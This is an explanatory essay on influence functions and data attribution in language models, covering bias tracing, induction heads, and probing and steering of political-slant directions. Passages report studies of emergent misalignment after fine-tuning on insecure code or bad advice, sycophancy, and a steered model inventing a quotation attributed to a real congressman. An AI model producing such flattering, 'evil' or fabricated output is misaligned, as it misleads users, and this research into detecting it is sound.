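Training adjusts a model's weights *θ* to make the average loss over *N* texts as small as possible. Now let one of these texts, *z*, count for slightly more, by an amount *ε*. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

If *ε* is −1/*N*, the extra term cancels the text's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting the text.

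1. Before the change, the weights sit at the minimum, so the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. The extra term adds a gradient of *ε*∇*L*(*z*). The weights have to move until the gradient of the average loss cancels it.
3. If the weights move by Δ*θ*, the gradient of the average loss changes by about *H*Δ*θ*. Here *H*, the Hessian, is a table that records how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. It measures how sharply the loss curves. The two gradients cancel when *H*Δ*θ* + *ε*∇*L*(*z*) = 0, so Δ*θ* = −*εH*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*).
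4. Let *f* be the quantity of interest, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" after "The nurse said that". Multiplying the gradient of *f* by Δ*θ* gives the change in *f*, and dividing by *ε* gives the influence of the text:

$$I(z,f) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The last factor is the text's push on the weights, and the inverse Hessian converts this push into a movement. The weights move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and only a little in directions where moving them would sharply raise the loss on many other texts. The gradient of *f* then converts the movement into a change in *f*. A positive influence means that *f* would rise if the text counted for more in training. Deleting the text changes *f* by about −*I*/*N*.

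A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, and ten training texts is small enough to check by hand. Suppose eight texts depend only on *a*. Each text's loss is half the squared distance between *a* and the value that predicts that text best. The other two texts depend on *b* in the same way. Training therefore sets each weight to the average of the best values for its texts. The curvature is 0.8 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the *a* component of a gradient by 1.25 and the *b* component by 5. Let *f* be *a* + *b*, whose gradient is (1, 1).

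The best value for text A is 2 above the trained value of *a*, and the best value for text B is 1 above the trained value of *b*. Their loss gradients are (−2, 0) and (0, −1), and their influences are 2.5 and 5. Dividing by ten gives the estimated effect of deleting each text:

| Deleted text | Estimated change in *f* | Estimate without the Hessian | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.29 |
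| B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1 |

Text B matters more because only one other text helps determine *b*. Leaving out the Hessian reverses the order. The full formula ranks the texts correctly but captures only half of B's effect, because it treats the deletion as a tiny change when B is half of the evidence about *b*. In a large collection, few texts make up that much of the evidence about anything, but a text about a rare name or occupation might.

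### What large networks violate

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. A flat direction has zero curvature, so the Hessian has no inverse.

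The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature. Adding 0.2 in the example would change the multipliers from 1.25 and 5 to 1 and 2.5. This makes the calculation work but slightly changes what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets the result for a neural network as how strongly the trained model responds when a text is given more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without the text would produce.

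Deleting a single text is also a questionable standard. Brunet and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of one text. And if a thousand texts all link nurses with women, deleting one changes almost nothing, although deleting all of them might remove the association.

Then there is the size of the Hessian. A model like GPT-2 Small has roughly 100 million weights, so its Hessian has about 10<sup>16</sup> entries. Researchers use several approximations:

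- Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradient of the text directly with the gradient of *f*. It is the cheapest method and can make the mistake in the table above.
- TrackStar compresses every gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection. It then estimates the curvature from how the entries of these lists vary together, and reduces the weight of components that dominate the gradients of the queries.
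- K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full table would have about 350 billion entries, and the two small ones have 1.2 million between them. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the amount of curvature in each direction.

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. These are strong simplifications, so researchers need to check the resulting scores by retraining.

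### Texts that speed up a copying head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for individual attention heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. In their version of the formula, *f* is a score for one internal unit rather than the loss on some answer. They also restricted the gradients and the Hessian to that unit's weights, which made the calculation much smaller.

Their main targets were two kinds of attention head involved in copying. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ms Okafor" has already appeared, the head raises the logit of "Okafor" when "Ms" comes up again. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. For an induction head, *f* is how much the head itself adds to the logits of the correct continuations in repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, *f* is its average attention weight on the preceding token.

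Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and scored the influence of every text from the part of training when each head forms. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored about a million texts from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They selected the 100,000 with the highest influence and trained again. In one set of runs, they ignored the gradients of the selected texts, which has the same effect as deleting them. In another, they inserted extra copies.

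Deleting these texts delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting the same number of random texts had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the scores identify texts that, at least as a group, help the heads form.

The selected texts controlled how fast the induction heads formed, but the ability to copy came from the collection as a whole. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted the selected texts or duplicated them, and an induction head still made some progress when they ignored a random 95% of the texts. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the selected texts as necessary for the heads to develop.

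Many of the highest-ranked texts were XML files, LaTeX documents, computer code, database rows, or meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". They have little in common except repetition, which induction heads use. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model extract the patterns and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the period they studied. The largest model improved more with patterns found using the smallest model (9.8%) than with patterns found using the largest model itself (2.6%).

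Someone looking for the source of copying might have read essays and novels but overlooked XML files. The texts that strengthen a gender direction might also be easy to overlook, such as lists of names or tables of sports results. The texts that Chen and colleagues found for one induction head also affected the other induction heads in the smallest model. If a stereotype is spread over many units, researchers may therefore be able to start from one unit and find texts that affect the rest.

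The method counts only a text's direct effect on the chosen unit, so it can miss a text that acts through an earlier one. For example, a text might help induction heads only by helping the previous-token heads they depend on. Another limitation is that the copying role can move between heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26, and other heads seem to have taken over its role.

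None of these experiments concerned a social bias. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to the learned features of a sparse autoencoder and to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but in both cases they only showed examples of high-ranking texts and did not retrain. The result about speed may not hold for a stereotype. Copying helps to predict almost any text, so no small group of texts is essential for learning it. Far fewer texts link nurses with women, so deleting the most influential of them might have a more lasting effect.

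### Influence on a direction

Most influence studies estimate which training texts made a particular answer more likely. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this tends to pick out texts that merely resemble the answer. In one of their examples, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder to group the influential texts by topic, and found that ordinary influence functions ranked topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food highly.

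They instead measure influence on a direction *v* in the model's activations, such as one found by a probe. For a test input with activation *a*, they measure how training texts affect *f* = *v* · *a*, which is how far *a* points along that direction. For the revenge example, this method ranked texts about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, and crime highly.

This takes as much compute to calculate as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derive a score from it that takes much less. The steps below use the same sign as the formula above.

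1. Let *J* be the table that records how each entry of the activation changes as each weight changes. By the chain rule, the gradient of *f* is *J*<sub>test</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*v*, and the gradient of the training text's loss is *J*<sub>train</sub><sup>⊤</sup>∇<sub>*a*</sub>*L*, where ∇<sub>*a*</sub>*L* is the gradient with respect to the activation.
2. Leave out the Hessian, as GradSim does. The influence is then

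$$-v^{\top} \left(J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\right) \nabla_a L$$

3. Leave out the product in brackets as well, which gives −*v* · ∇<sub>*a*</sub>*L*. This score is high if moving the activation along *v* would make the training text easier to predict.
4. Replace the gradient with a difference between two activations, one for the answer *y* in the training text and one for the answer *y*′ that the model would have written itself:

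$$v \cdot \left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

Other researchers had already proposed this last score, the projection difference, without deriving it from influence functions. The vector filter is an even simpler score that leaves out the model's own answer and uses only *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*).

The third step is the most drastic because it removes the product in brackets, which describes how far a weight change caused by the training text carries over to the test input. Without that product, the formula no longer depends on the test input, so a weight change caused by arithmetic problems counts as much for a question about revenge as one caused by threats.

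Leaving out the model's own answer can also change the ranking. Suppose the training answer in one text has a projection of 2.0 on the direction and the model's own answer has 1.7, while in a second text the projections are 1.4 and 0.4. The vector filter ranks the first text higher (2.0 against 1.4), but the projection difference ranks the second higher (1.0 against 0.3), because the model already writes much as the first text does and has little to learn from it.

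Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for the two slowest methods don't include preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure computer code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Each was mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. Earlier work had shown that training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another language model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were from 0 to 100. They then removed the examples that each method ranked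 highest or lowest, and fine-tuned again.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating, and Concept Influence did best on all four collections. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples sometimes made the model worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full collection and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. The scores that need little compute did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour being measured. On the mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, as one would expect given the missing product in brackets.

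They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations between people and assistants, written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a related model, Qwen2-7B, on the whole collection raised its conversational ability score from 38 to 67 but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter judged safest gave the same ability score and an evil rating of only 0.8. All these evil ratings are very low, and much of the gain comes from needing only 5% of the examples.

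The methods often identify different texts as influential. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on different kinds of information, such as gradients, activations or shared words, produced rankings of the training texts that had little in common, and how similar the rankings were depended on the task. A list of influential texts therefore depends partly on the method, just as a list of learned features depends partly on the autoencoder.

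Mathematically, *v* could be a direction for race or gender, but Kowal and colleagues studied "evil" and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user. Their experiments also start from a model that already contains the direction. They show which fine-tuning texts strengthen a behaviour linked to it, but the direction itself presumably arose in the original training, and the texts that produced it remain unknown.

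### Requests to describe ethnic and religious groups

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) examines when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses harmful requests, and reports a result closer to a demographic bias. One of the model's learned features, number 2286, is active on requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32% of the 50 harmful requests that activated this feature most strongly, compared with a baseline of 42.9%.

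The researchers traced changes in a simplified substitute for the model, a weighted sum of 75 learned features fitted to predict the log-probability that the model starts its answer with "I can't". Feature 2286 had a weight of −3.14, so the more active it was, the lower the predicted chance of a refusal. They then took 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they trained the model for one step and measured how the features' activations and the log-probability of "I can't" changed. From these changes they calculated how the weights of the sum would shift.

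The example that pushed the weight of feature 2286 furthest towards refusal was a refusal to "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English". This is plausible, because questions about someone's English are often about their origin. But a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog also pushed the weight strongly towards refusal, and the other examples pushed it the same way to varying degrees.

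The way they fitted the sum may explain part of this. It has no constant term, the activations are never negative, and the log-probabilities are far below zero. Suppose the sum had a single feature, with strengths of 1 and 2 on two prompts, and the log-probability of "I can't" were −20 on both. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, the best fit would be

$$w = \frac{1(-20) + 2(-20)}{1^2 + 2^2} = -12$$

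even though the feature has nothing to do with refusal. If fine-tuning raised both log-probabilities to −10, the weight would rise to −6. So an example that makes the model refuse everything a little more often could appear to correct its handling of ethnic groups. The lower refusal rate on requests that activate feature 2286 doesn't depend on this calculation, but the ranking of the 200 examples does.

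The sum is also a rough substitute. It predicted refusals of harmful requests with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Habibi and colleagues did retrain the model after removing examples whose main effect fell on an unintended feature. When people reviewed the list first, the retrained model correctly decided whether to refuse or answer 84.0% of the time, up from 79.5% with all 200 examples. The researchers didn't compare this with removing random examples or test whether the removal changed how the model treats requests about ethnic groups.

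Even if the ranking is right, it shows only which safety examples would change the model's response to such requests. It doesn't show which texts led the model to recognise these groups or to learn stereotypes about them.

### Checking influence against a known answer

All these methods could give high scores to texts that share an incidental property with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for this by creating cases in which they knew where a model had learned something.

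1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and remove every text that contains it from the collection.
2. Train one model on the full collection and another on what remains.
3. Keep the test questions that only the first model gets right. It must have learned the answers from the removed texts.
4. Compute influence for those questions and count how many of the ten highest-ranked texts come from the removed set.

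Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked texts by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They compared the influence methods with BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share with a query.

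Removing a construction usually worked as intended. For words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to isolate. Removing the texts about a fact lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 points, and only 261 facts met the requirement in the third step.

| Property | Highest share of the top ten from the removed texts | Best influence method | BM25 compared with that method |
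|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| "Anymore", "ever" and similar words | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | K-FAC | Better (100%) |
| Facts, mixed public-domain texts | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

GradSim was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods, which suggests that the curvature correction is worth the extra computation. K-FAC was the most reliable overall and came close to TrackStar on facts.

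The worst result for grammar was on the property closest to gender bias, where the sentences in each pair differ only in a pronoun, as they would in a test of whether "she" or "he" follows "nurse". BM25 probably succeeds here because it can search for the pronoun. That wouldn't help much with a stereotype, since a search for "she" returns millions of sentences that have nothing to do with nurses.

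About two-thirds of the Wikipedia sentences ranked highest for facts mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, for instance Paris but not France. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a scaling step that gives every text's gradient the same length, so a single name counts for a lot in a very short text. A list of texts behind a racial association could fill up with bare names for the same reason.

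A highly ranked text from outside the removed set isn't necessarily a mistake, though. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Dai and colleagues tested such indirect evidence by retraining small models. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the phenomenon, about 2.5% of the collection, and retrained from five different starting points.

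In every case, this lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less. Deleting 60,000 direct examples also lowered it less for the five phenomena that had enough of them, but the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence.

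The two studies show that finding texts that contain a property is a different task from finding the texts a model learned it from. BM25 can be excellent at the first task but poor at the second. Sindlinger's percentages therefore probably understate how useful influence functions are for tracing causes. Dai's retraining supports the scores only for large groups of sentences. Neither study justifies identifying a single article as the source of a bias.

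### How much of the chain researchers have confirmed

A complete explanation of a demographic bias would connect training texts to an internal state, and that state to a biased output. Researchers have confirmed several of these connections, but in different models and mostly for different behaviours.

| Study | Changed the text and retrained | Internal state examined | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
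| Brunet and colleagues | Yes | Word vectors | Association of science with men |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | Yes | None | Stereotyped reading of pronouns |
| Karvonen and Marks | No | Directions for race and gender | Unequal interview decisions |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Attention heads | Copying |
| Kowal and colleagues | Yes, in fine-tuning | Directions | "Evil" answers and sycophancy |
| Habibi and colleagues | Yes, but without testing the group feature | Learned features | Refusing harmful requests |

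Brunet's study traces a social bias to training data most fully, because it predicted which articles affected the bias and confirmed the prediction by retraining. But that bias is a property of the word vectors themselves, so there was no further output to explain. None of these studies has confirmed every link from training texts to internal representation to output for a demographic bias in a language model.

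Researchers could try to close the gap by using an OLMo model, whose training text is public, and computing how much each text influenced its gender direction. The computing time would not rule this out. Chen and colleagues used 384 hours of processor time to score texts for one unit of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Choosing which stage of training to examine is harder, because the late edits in the pronoun experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2 probably came after the gender direction had formed. Researchers could use saved checkpoints to find when it formed, as Klein and colleagues did for their Dutch model. They could then score the texts from that period, delete the most influential ones and resume training from a checkpoint just before the period began.

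## What a political direction represents, for philosophers and for engineers

Researchers name a direction before they trace it to training texts, and the name can be wrong. If the "evil" direction that Kowal and colleagues studied had mostly tracked rudeness, their search would have found the sources of rudeness instead. Political slant is a good case for examining such names because political scientists have measures of it that don't depend on any language model.

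### Finding slant in attention heads

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for political slant in Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They measured each politician's views with DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. Scores range from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and lawmakers who vote together get similar scores.

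The researchers wrote 552 prompts, one for each person with a score in the Congress of 2019 to 2021. Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head, which in Llama-2 means 1,024 lists of 128 numbers. For each head they then trained a linear probe, by finding the weights *θ* that minimise

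$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the head's output for lawmaker *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is that lawmaker's score. The second term keeps the weights small, so the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples. The weights also define a direction, and the head's output should lie further along it for more conservative lawmakers.

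Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half of the lawmakers and tested it on the other half. The probe on the best head in Llama-2 put the unseen lawmakers in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. More flexible probes did no better, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models might have memorised them. To check, the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts of the form "[outlet] reported that" for 400 American news outlets. They compared the probes' outputs with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels judge individual articles. The combined outputs for the 32 best heads had a rank correlation with these ratings of 0.80 in Llama-2, 0.76 in Mistral and 0.72 in Vicuna.

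They also steered the models by changing the outputs of the best heads at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, \sigma\, \theta$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations and *α* sets the strength. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control, and GPT-4o rated their slant. (On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten people's.) Higher values of *α* gave more conservative essays, with a correlation of 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The steered text could be muddled. Pushed to the right, Llama-2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. When *α* went beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the responses were coherent.

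### Ideology, party or vocabulary

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, what the state is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute the double use of "feature" to a failure to make this distinction. Here the vehicle is the position of certain heads' outputs along the probes' directions. Its content could be a politician's ideology, the politician's party, or the vocabulary that people on one political side tend to use.

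Jerry Fodor explained in the 1980s why correlation can't settle what something represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate his disjunction problem with a brain state that occurs when somebody sees a dog. In poor light, a horse might cause the same state. That seems like a mistake, but if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs *or* horses in poor light, and it is never mistaken. The race feature in Gemma-2 raises the same problem, because it responded both to mentions of African Americans and to gunshot wounds.

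Suppose a Republican who often votes with the Democrats has an ideology score of 0.1, and the probe predicts 0.5. The prediction is an error if the direction represents ideology, but not if it represents party.

Party alone would produce much of the reported accuracy. In that Congress the two parties were nearly equal in size and hardly overlapped on the DW-NOMINATE scale. With two equal groups and no overlap, three-quarters of the variation in rank lies between the groups. A probe that always gets the party right therefore has a rank correlation of

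$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\, r$$

where *r* is its average rank correlation within each party. A probe that knows the party and nothing else scores 0.75. To reach 0.85, it needs an *r* of about 0.4, so the best head probably does carry something beyond party. Whether that extra something is ideology is harder to say, since region or religion could also help to order the members of one party.

One of Kim's controls doesn't settle whether the probes detect more than party membership. The researchers trained new probes on the cubes of the scores. The rank correlation stayed at about 0.84, but the share of variance explained fell from about 0.8 to 0.6, which suggests that the heads track the score itself better than its cube. However, a probe that detected only party would show a similar drop. Suppose each party has three members, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in one party and -0.2, -0.4 and -0.6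 in the other. Party explains 86% of the variance in these scores but only 54% of the variance in their cubes, because cubing spreads out the members of each party.

In a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the probing experiment and got scores of 0.854 for Llama-2 and 0.881 for the newer Llama 3.1. When Nourji instead prompted the models to reverse the letters of each lawmaker's name, the best heads still scored 0.77 in Llama-2, 0.68 in Llama 3.1 and 0.69 in Qwen 2.5. A politician's name is evidently enough to call up political information, even when the task doesn't require it. The Llama-2 figure is also close to what party alone would give.

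The results for news outlets don't distinguish between the candidate interpretations either. The prompts contained only an outlet's name, and a model that associates Fox News with Republicans could place it correctly by party.

The direction seems less likely to represent vocabulary alone. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) tests a model that predicts DW-NOMINATE scores from the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases in congressional speeches. On television news, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.225. A direction that represented only such phrases would probably transfer badly too. The comparison is loose, however, because the television study used transcripts and Kim's probes used the names of outlets.

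Kim and colleagues ran the probes over essays that named no politician. The probes scored a passage about a woman's right to make decisions about her own body as liberal, and one that called abortion the termination of a human life as conservative. This counts against the idea that the direction only stores facts about famous people. But the passages differ in both argument and wording, so the result can't show which of the two the heads respond to.

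### A direction trained on party labels

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used party labels to find a direction that behaves much like Kim's. She trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labelled Republican or Democrat. At layer 18, the direction separated the two parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 by a more conservative estimate.

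Steering along this direction changed the opinions the model expressed. When Tam steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American, and when she steered right, it wrote of "a nightmare for taxpayers". Since a direction trained on party labels can change the stance of a text, Kim's steering results don't prove that their direction represents ideology.

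Some of Tam's examples don't fit a simple left-right scale. When steered right, the model argued that repealing Obamacare would raise costs for people with existing illnesses, and it defended the legality of a Supreme Court with 13 judges. When steered left, it portrayed Barack Obama as calling an enlarged Court a "grave threat" to democracy. Tam treats the Obamacare case as a change of style, since the left version quotes a Democratic senator and the right one cites medical associations. The Court examples are harder to explain, because the stance seems to have moved opposite to the steering. Perhaps the direction mixes ideas with habits of speech and sourcing, or steering that strongly makes the output somewhat disordered. Five published examples from a set of 150 prompts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

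### Content from function

Ruth Millikan answers Fodor by arguing that a state's content depends on its function, which in turn depends on its history. A heart makes a thumping sound and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, a state is about dogs if it was useful because it responded to dogs, so it is in error when a horse triggers it in poor light.

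Language models did not evolve, but training keeps the weights that predict text well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that this is enough of a selection process. On that view, the political heads represent whatever made them useful for predicting words. A speaker's party and the phrases each side prefers would often help with that prediction, while voting records rarely would.

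This narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle the question. In recent American text, conservatives are mostly Republicans and mostly talk like Republicans, so a head that tracked any one of these properties would have received nearly the same reward. Selection can't distinguish between properties that rarely occurred separately during training.

Basing content on history also raises a problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no evolutionary past, so by Millikan's account its brain states are about nothing, even though it talks and acts like the original. The same would be true of a file of random numbers that happened to match Llama-2's weights. As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea relaxes the historical requirement. He accepts that the copy's states have no settled content at first, but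 thinks they can acquire it as the copy learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Shea also gives weight to how the rest of the system uses a state, which researchers can examine directly in a language model.

An engineer would see no difference between Llama-2 and its accidental twin, since steering would work equally well in both.

### Harding's three tests

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned ideas like these into tests for language models. Under her tests, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property, causing the model to act on the mistake.

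Kim's heads pass the information test for some political property, though it isn't clear which. A common way to check is iterative null-space projection, which *Amnesic Probing* used on BERT, but Williams and colleagues mention Harding's warning about it. The method trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the probe's direction and repeats until no linear probe can predict the property. Using it to delete party would also delete nearly everything that predicts ideology, so any damage to the model's political writing would look the same whichever property the model had been using.

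The evidence that the model uses this information is good for some heads and poor for others. Heads in two regions of Llama-2 predict slant, but only steering in layers 1 to 21 changed the essays (a correlation of 0.54 with *α*). Steering in layers 22 to 32 had no effect (−0.02). The late heads may carry political information that later computation doesn't use, like the unused unit in the adding network. Or the earlier layers may already have determined what the model will write.

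Ablation is a better guide to what a model normally uses, but Tam's results are mixed. After Tam removed the party direction, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally and called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", but it kept a left-leaning tone on Obamacare. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers restore the signal. Her examples include no completions from the unaltered model, so they don't show how much ablation changed.

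Kim's experiments did not test whether the attention heads can misrepresent someone's politics, because the steered essays began "Regarding [issue], I believe that" and no particular person was speaking. Othello-GPT passed a test for misrepresentation when its moves followed the edited board. The political equivalent would be to start with "In 2019, Bernie Sanders said that", steer the heads toward the political right, and see whether the model has Sanders speak and vote like a conservative.

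In one of Tam's examples, she steered Llama 3.1 right on the prompt "Bernie Sanders represents", and the model wrote "the radical left" and credited the text to a conservative columnist. The direction seems to affect who is speaking rather than the beliefs the model attributes to Sanders. In Kim's original prompts, the politician named is also the speaker, so the probes could have picked up either the speaker's politics or those attributed to the named politician.

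### Separating the candidates

To find out what Kim's direction represents, researchers need cases in which ideology, party and vocabulary don't match in the usual way. Some past politicians would qualify, since a number of southern Democrats once voted to the right of many Republicans. Invented politicians would be better, because the model can't have memorised anything about them. Nourji also recommends using non-politicians' names, analyses that control for party, and interventions.

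1. Write short descriptions of invented politicians, varying party, voting record and wording independently.
2. End each one with "[name] said that" and measure the heads' outputs along Kim's directions.
3. Patch the position along the direction from one description into another, so that the change stays within the normal range.
4. Ask the model which party the politician belongs to and how they would vote on a new bill, and have it continue their speech. Repeat with random directions for comparison.

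The candidates make different predictions for the second step:

| Description | If it tracks ideology | If it tracks party | If it tracks vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat with a conservative record, plain wording | Conservative | Liberal | Neutral |
| Republican with a liberal record, plain wording | Liberal | Conservative | Neutral |
| No party or record, typical Republican phrases | Neutral | Neutral | Conservative |

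The fourth step tests use and misrepresentation together. A patch that changed the expected vote but not the stated party would be good evidence that the direction represents ideology. Adding prompts such as "A critic of [name] said that" would separate the speaker's politics from those of the person under discussion.

All three properties might change the reading. The direction would then represent a combination of them, roughly "this side of American politics", and there might be no fact about which single property it represents.

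### Does it beat asking?

Engineers can leave open what the direction represents and ask whether it does some job better than a simpler tool. A simpler way to place politicians on a scale is to question the model, which requires no access to its activations. Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, had a language model compare senators and built a scale from its answers. That scale matched people's perceptions of the senators better than DW-NOMINATE did, both overall and within each party.

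For tweets, the direction identifies the author's party better than asking the model does. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 for the party, its answers were correct 64.4% of the time. The two parties' readings along her direction lie 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of readings are normally distributed with equal spread, a single cut-off would classify about 83% of an evenly split sample correctly. Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. But the probe was trained on labelled tweets and the model was given none, so it would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the words of the same tweets.

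Kim and colleagues also propose using their probes to monitor slant as a model writes. GPT-4o already rates the slant of finished essays. A probe takes less computation and gives a score for every token, but a score of zero may not mean neutral. When the three models wrote about the nine issues without steering, the probes' average scores were slightly conservative, at 0.14 for Mistral and 0.05 for the other two. Yet GPT-4o rated the unsteered essays in the steering experiment as somewhat liberal for all three models. The prompts were different, which may explain part of the disagreement. The probes' scale also comes from lawmakers' names in a fixed sentence, so there is little reason to expect zero on that scale to mean neutral in an essay.

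Steering is an alternative to controlling what a model writes with an instruction such as "write as a conservative". A correlation of 0.61 between *α* and slant doesn't show that steering works better than an instruction. Steering can also have side effects that matter more than slant. With the weakest steering Tam tried, the model invented a quotation and a tax figure and attributed them to a real Republican congressman. But in the hiring study, editing the model's internal directions for race closed gaps that instructions had left open.

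Results also differ by task. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested a liberal-conservative direction on several tasks. According to Nourji's summary, the direction transferred to detecting bias but not to simulating people's voting preferences.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this kind of test more generally. They proposed to judge their research by measurable progress on practical tasks, and to try simple methods before complicated ones. A researcher can tell a convincing story about a direction for years without finding out that it is false, but if a probe misses biased text that a plain prompt catches, the failure is obvious at once. By that standard, whether the political direction represents ideology or party matters only if the answer changes how well the direction works on such tasks.

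### Truth probes and the word "not"

What a direction represents sometimes affects how well a probe works. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false sentences. Other researchers had found truth directions by a different method. When the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes generalised poorly.

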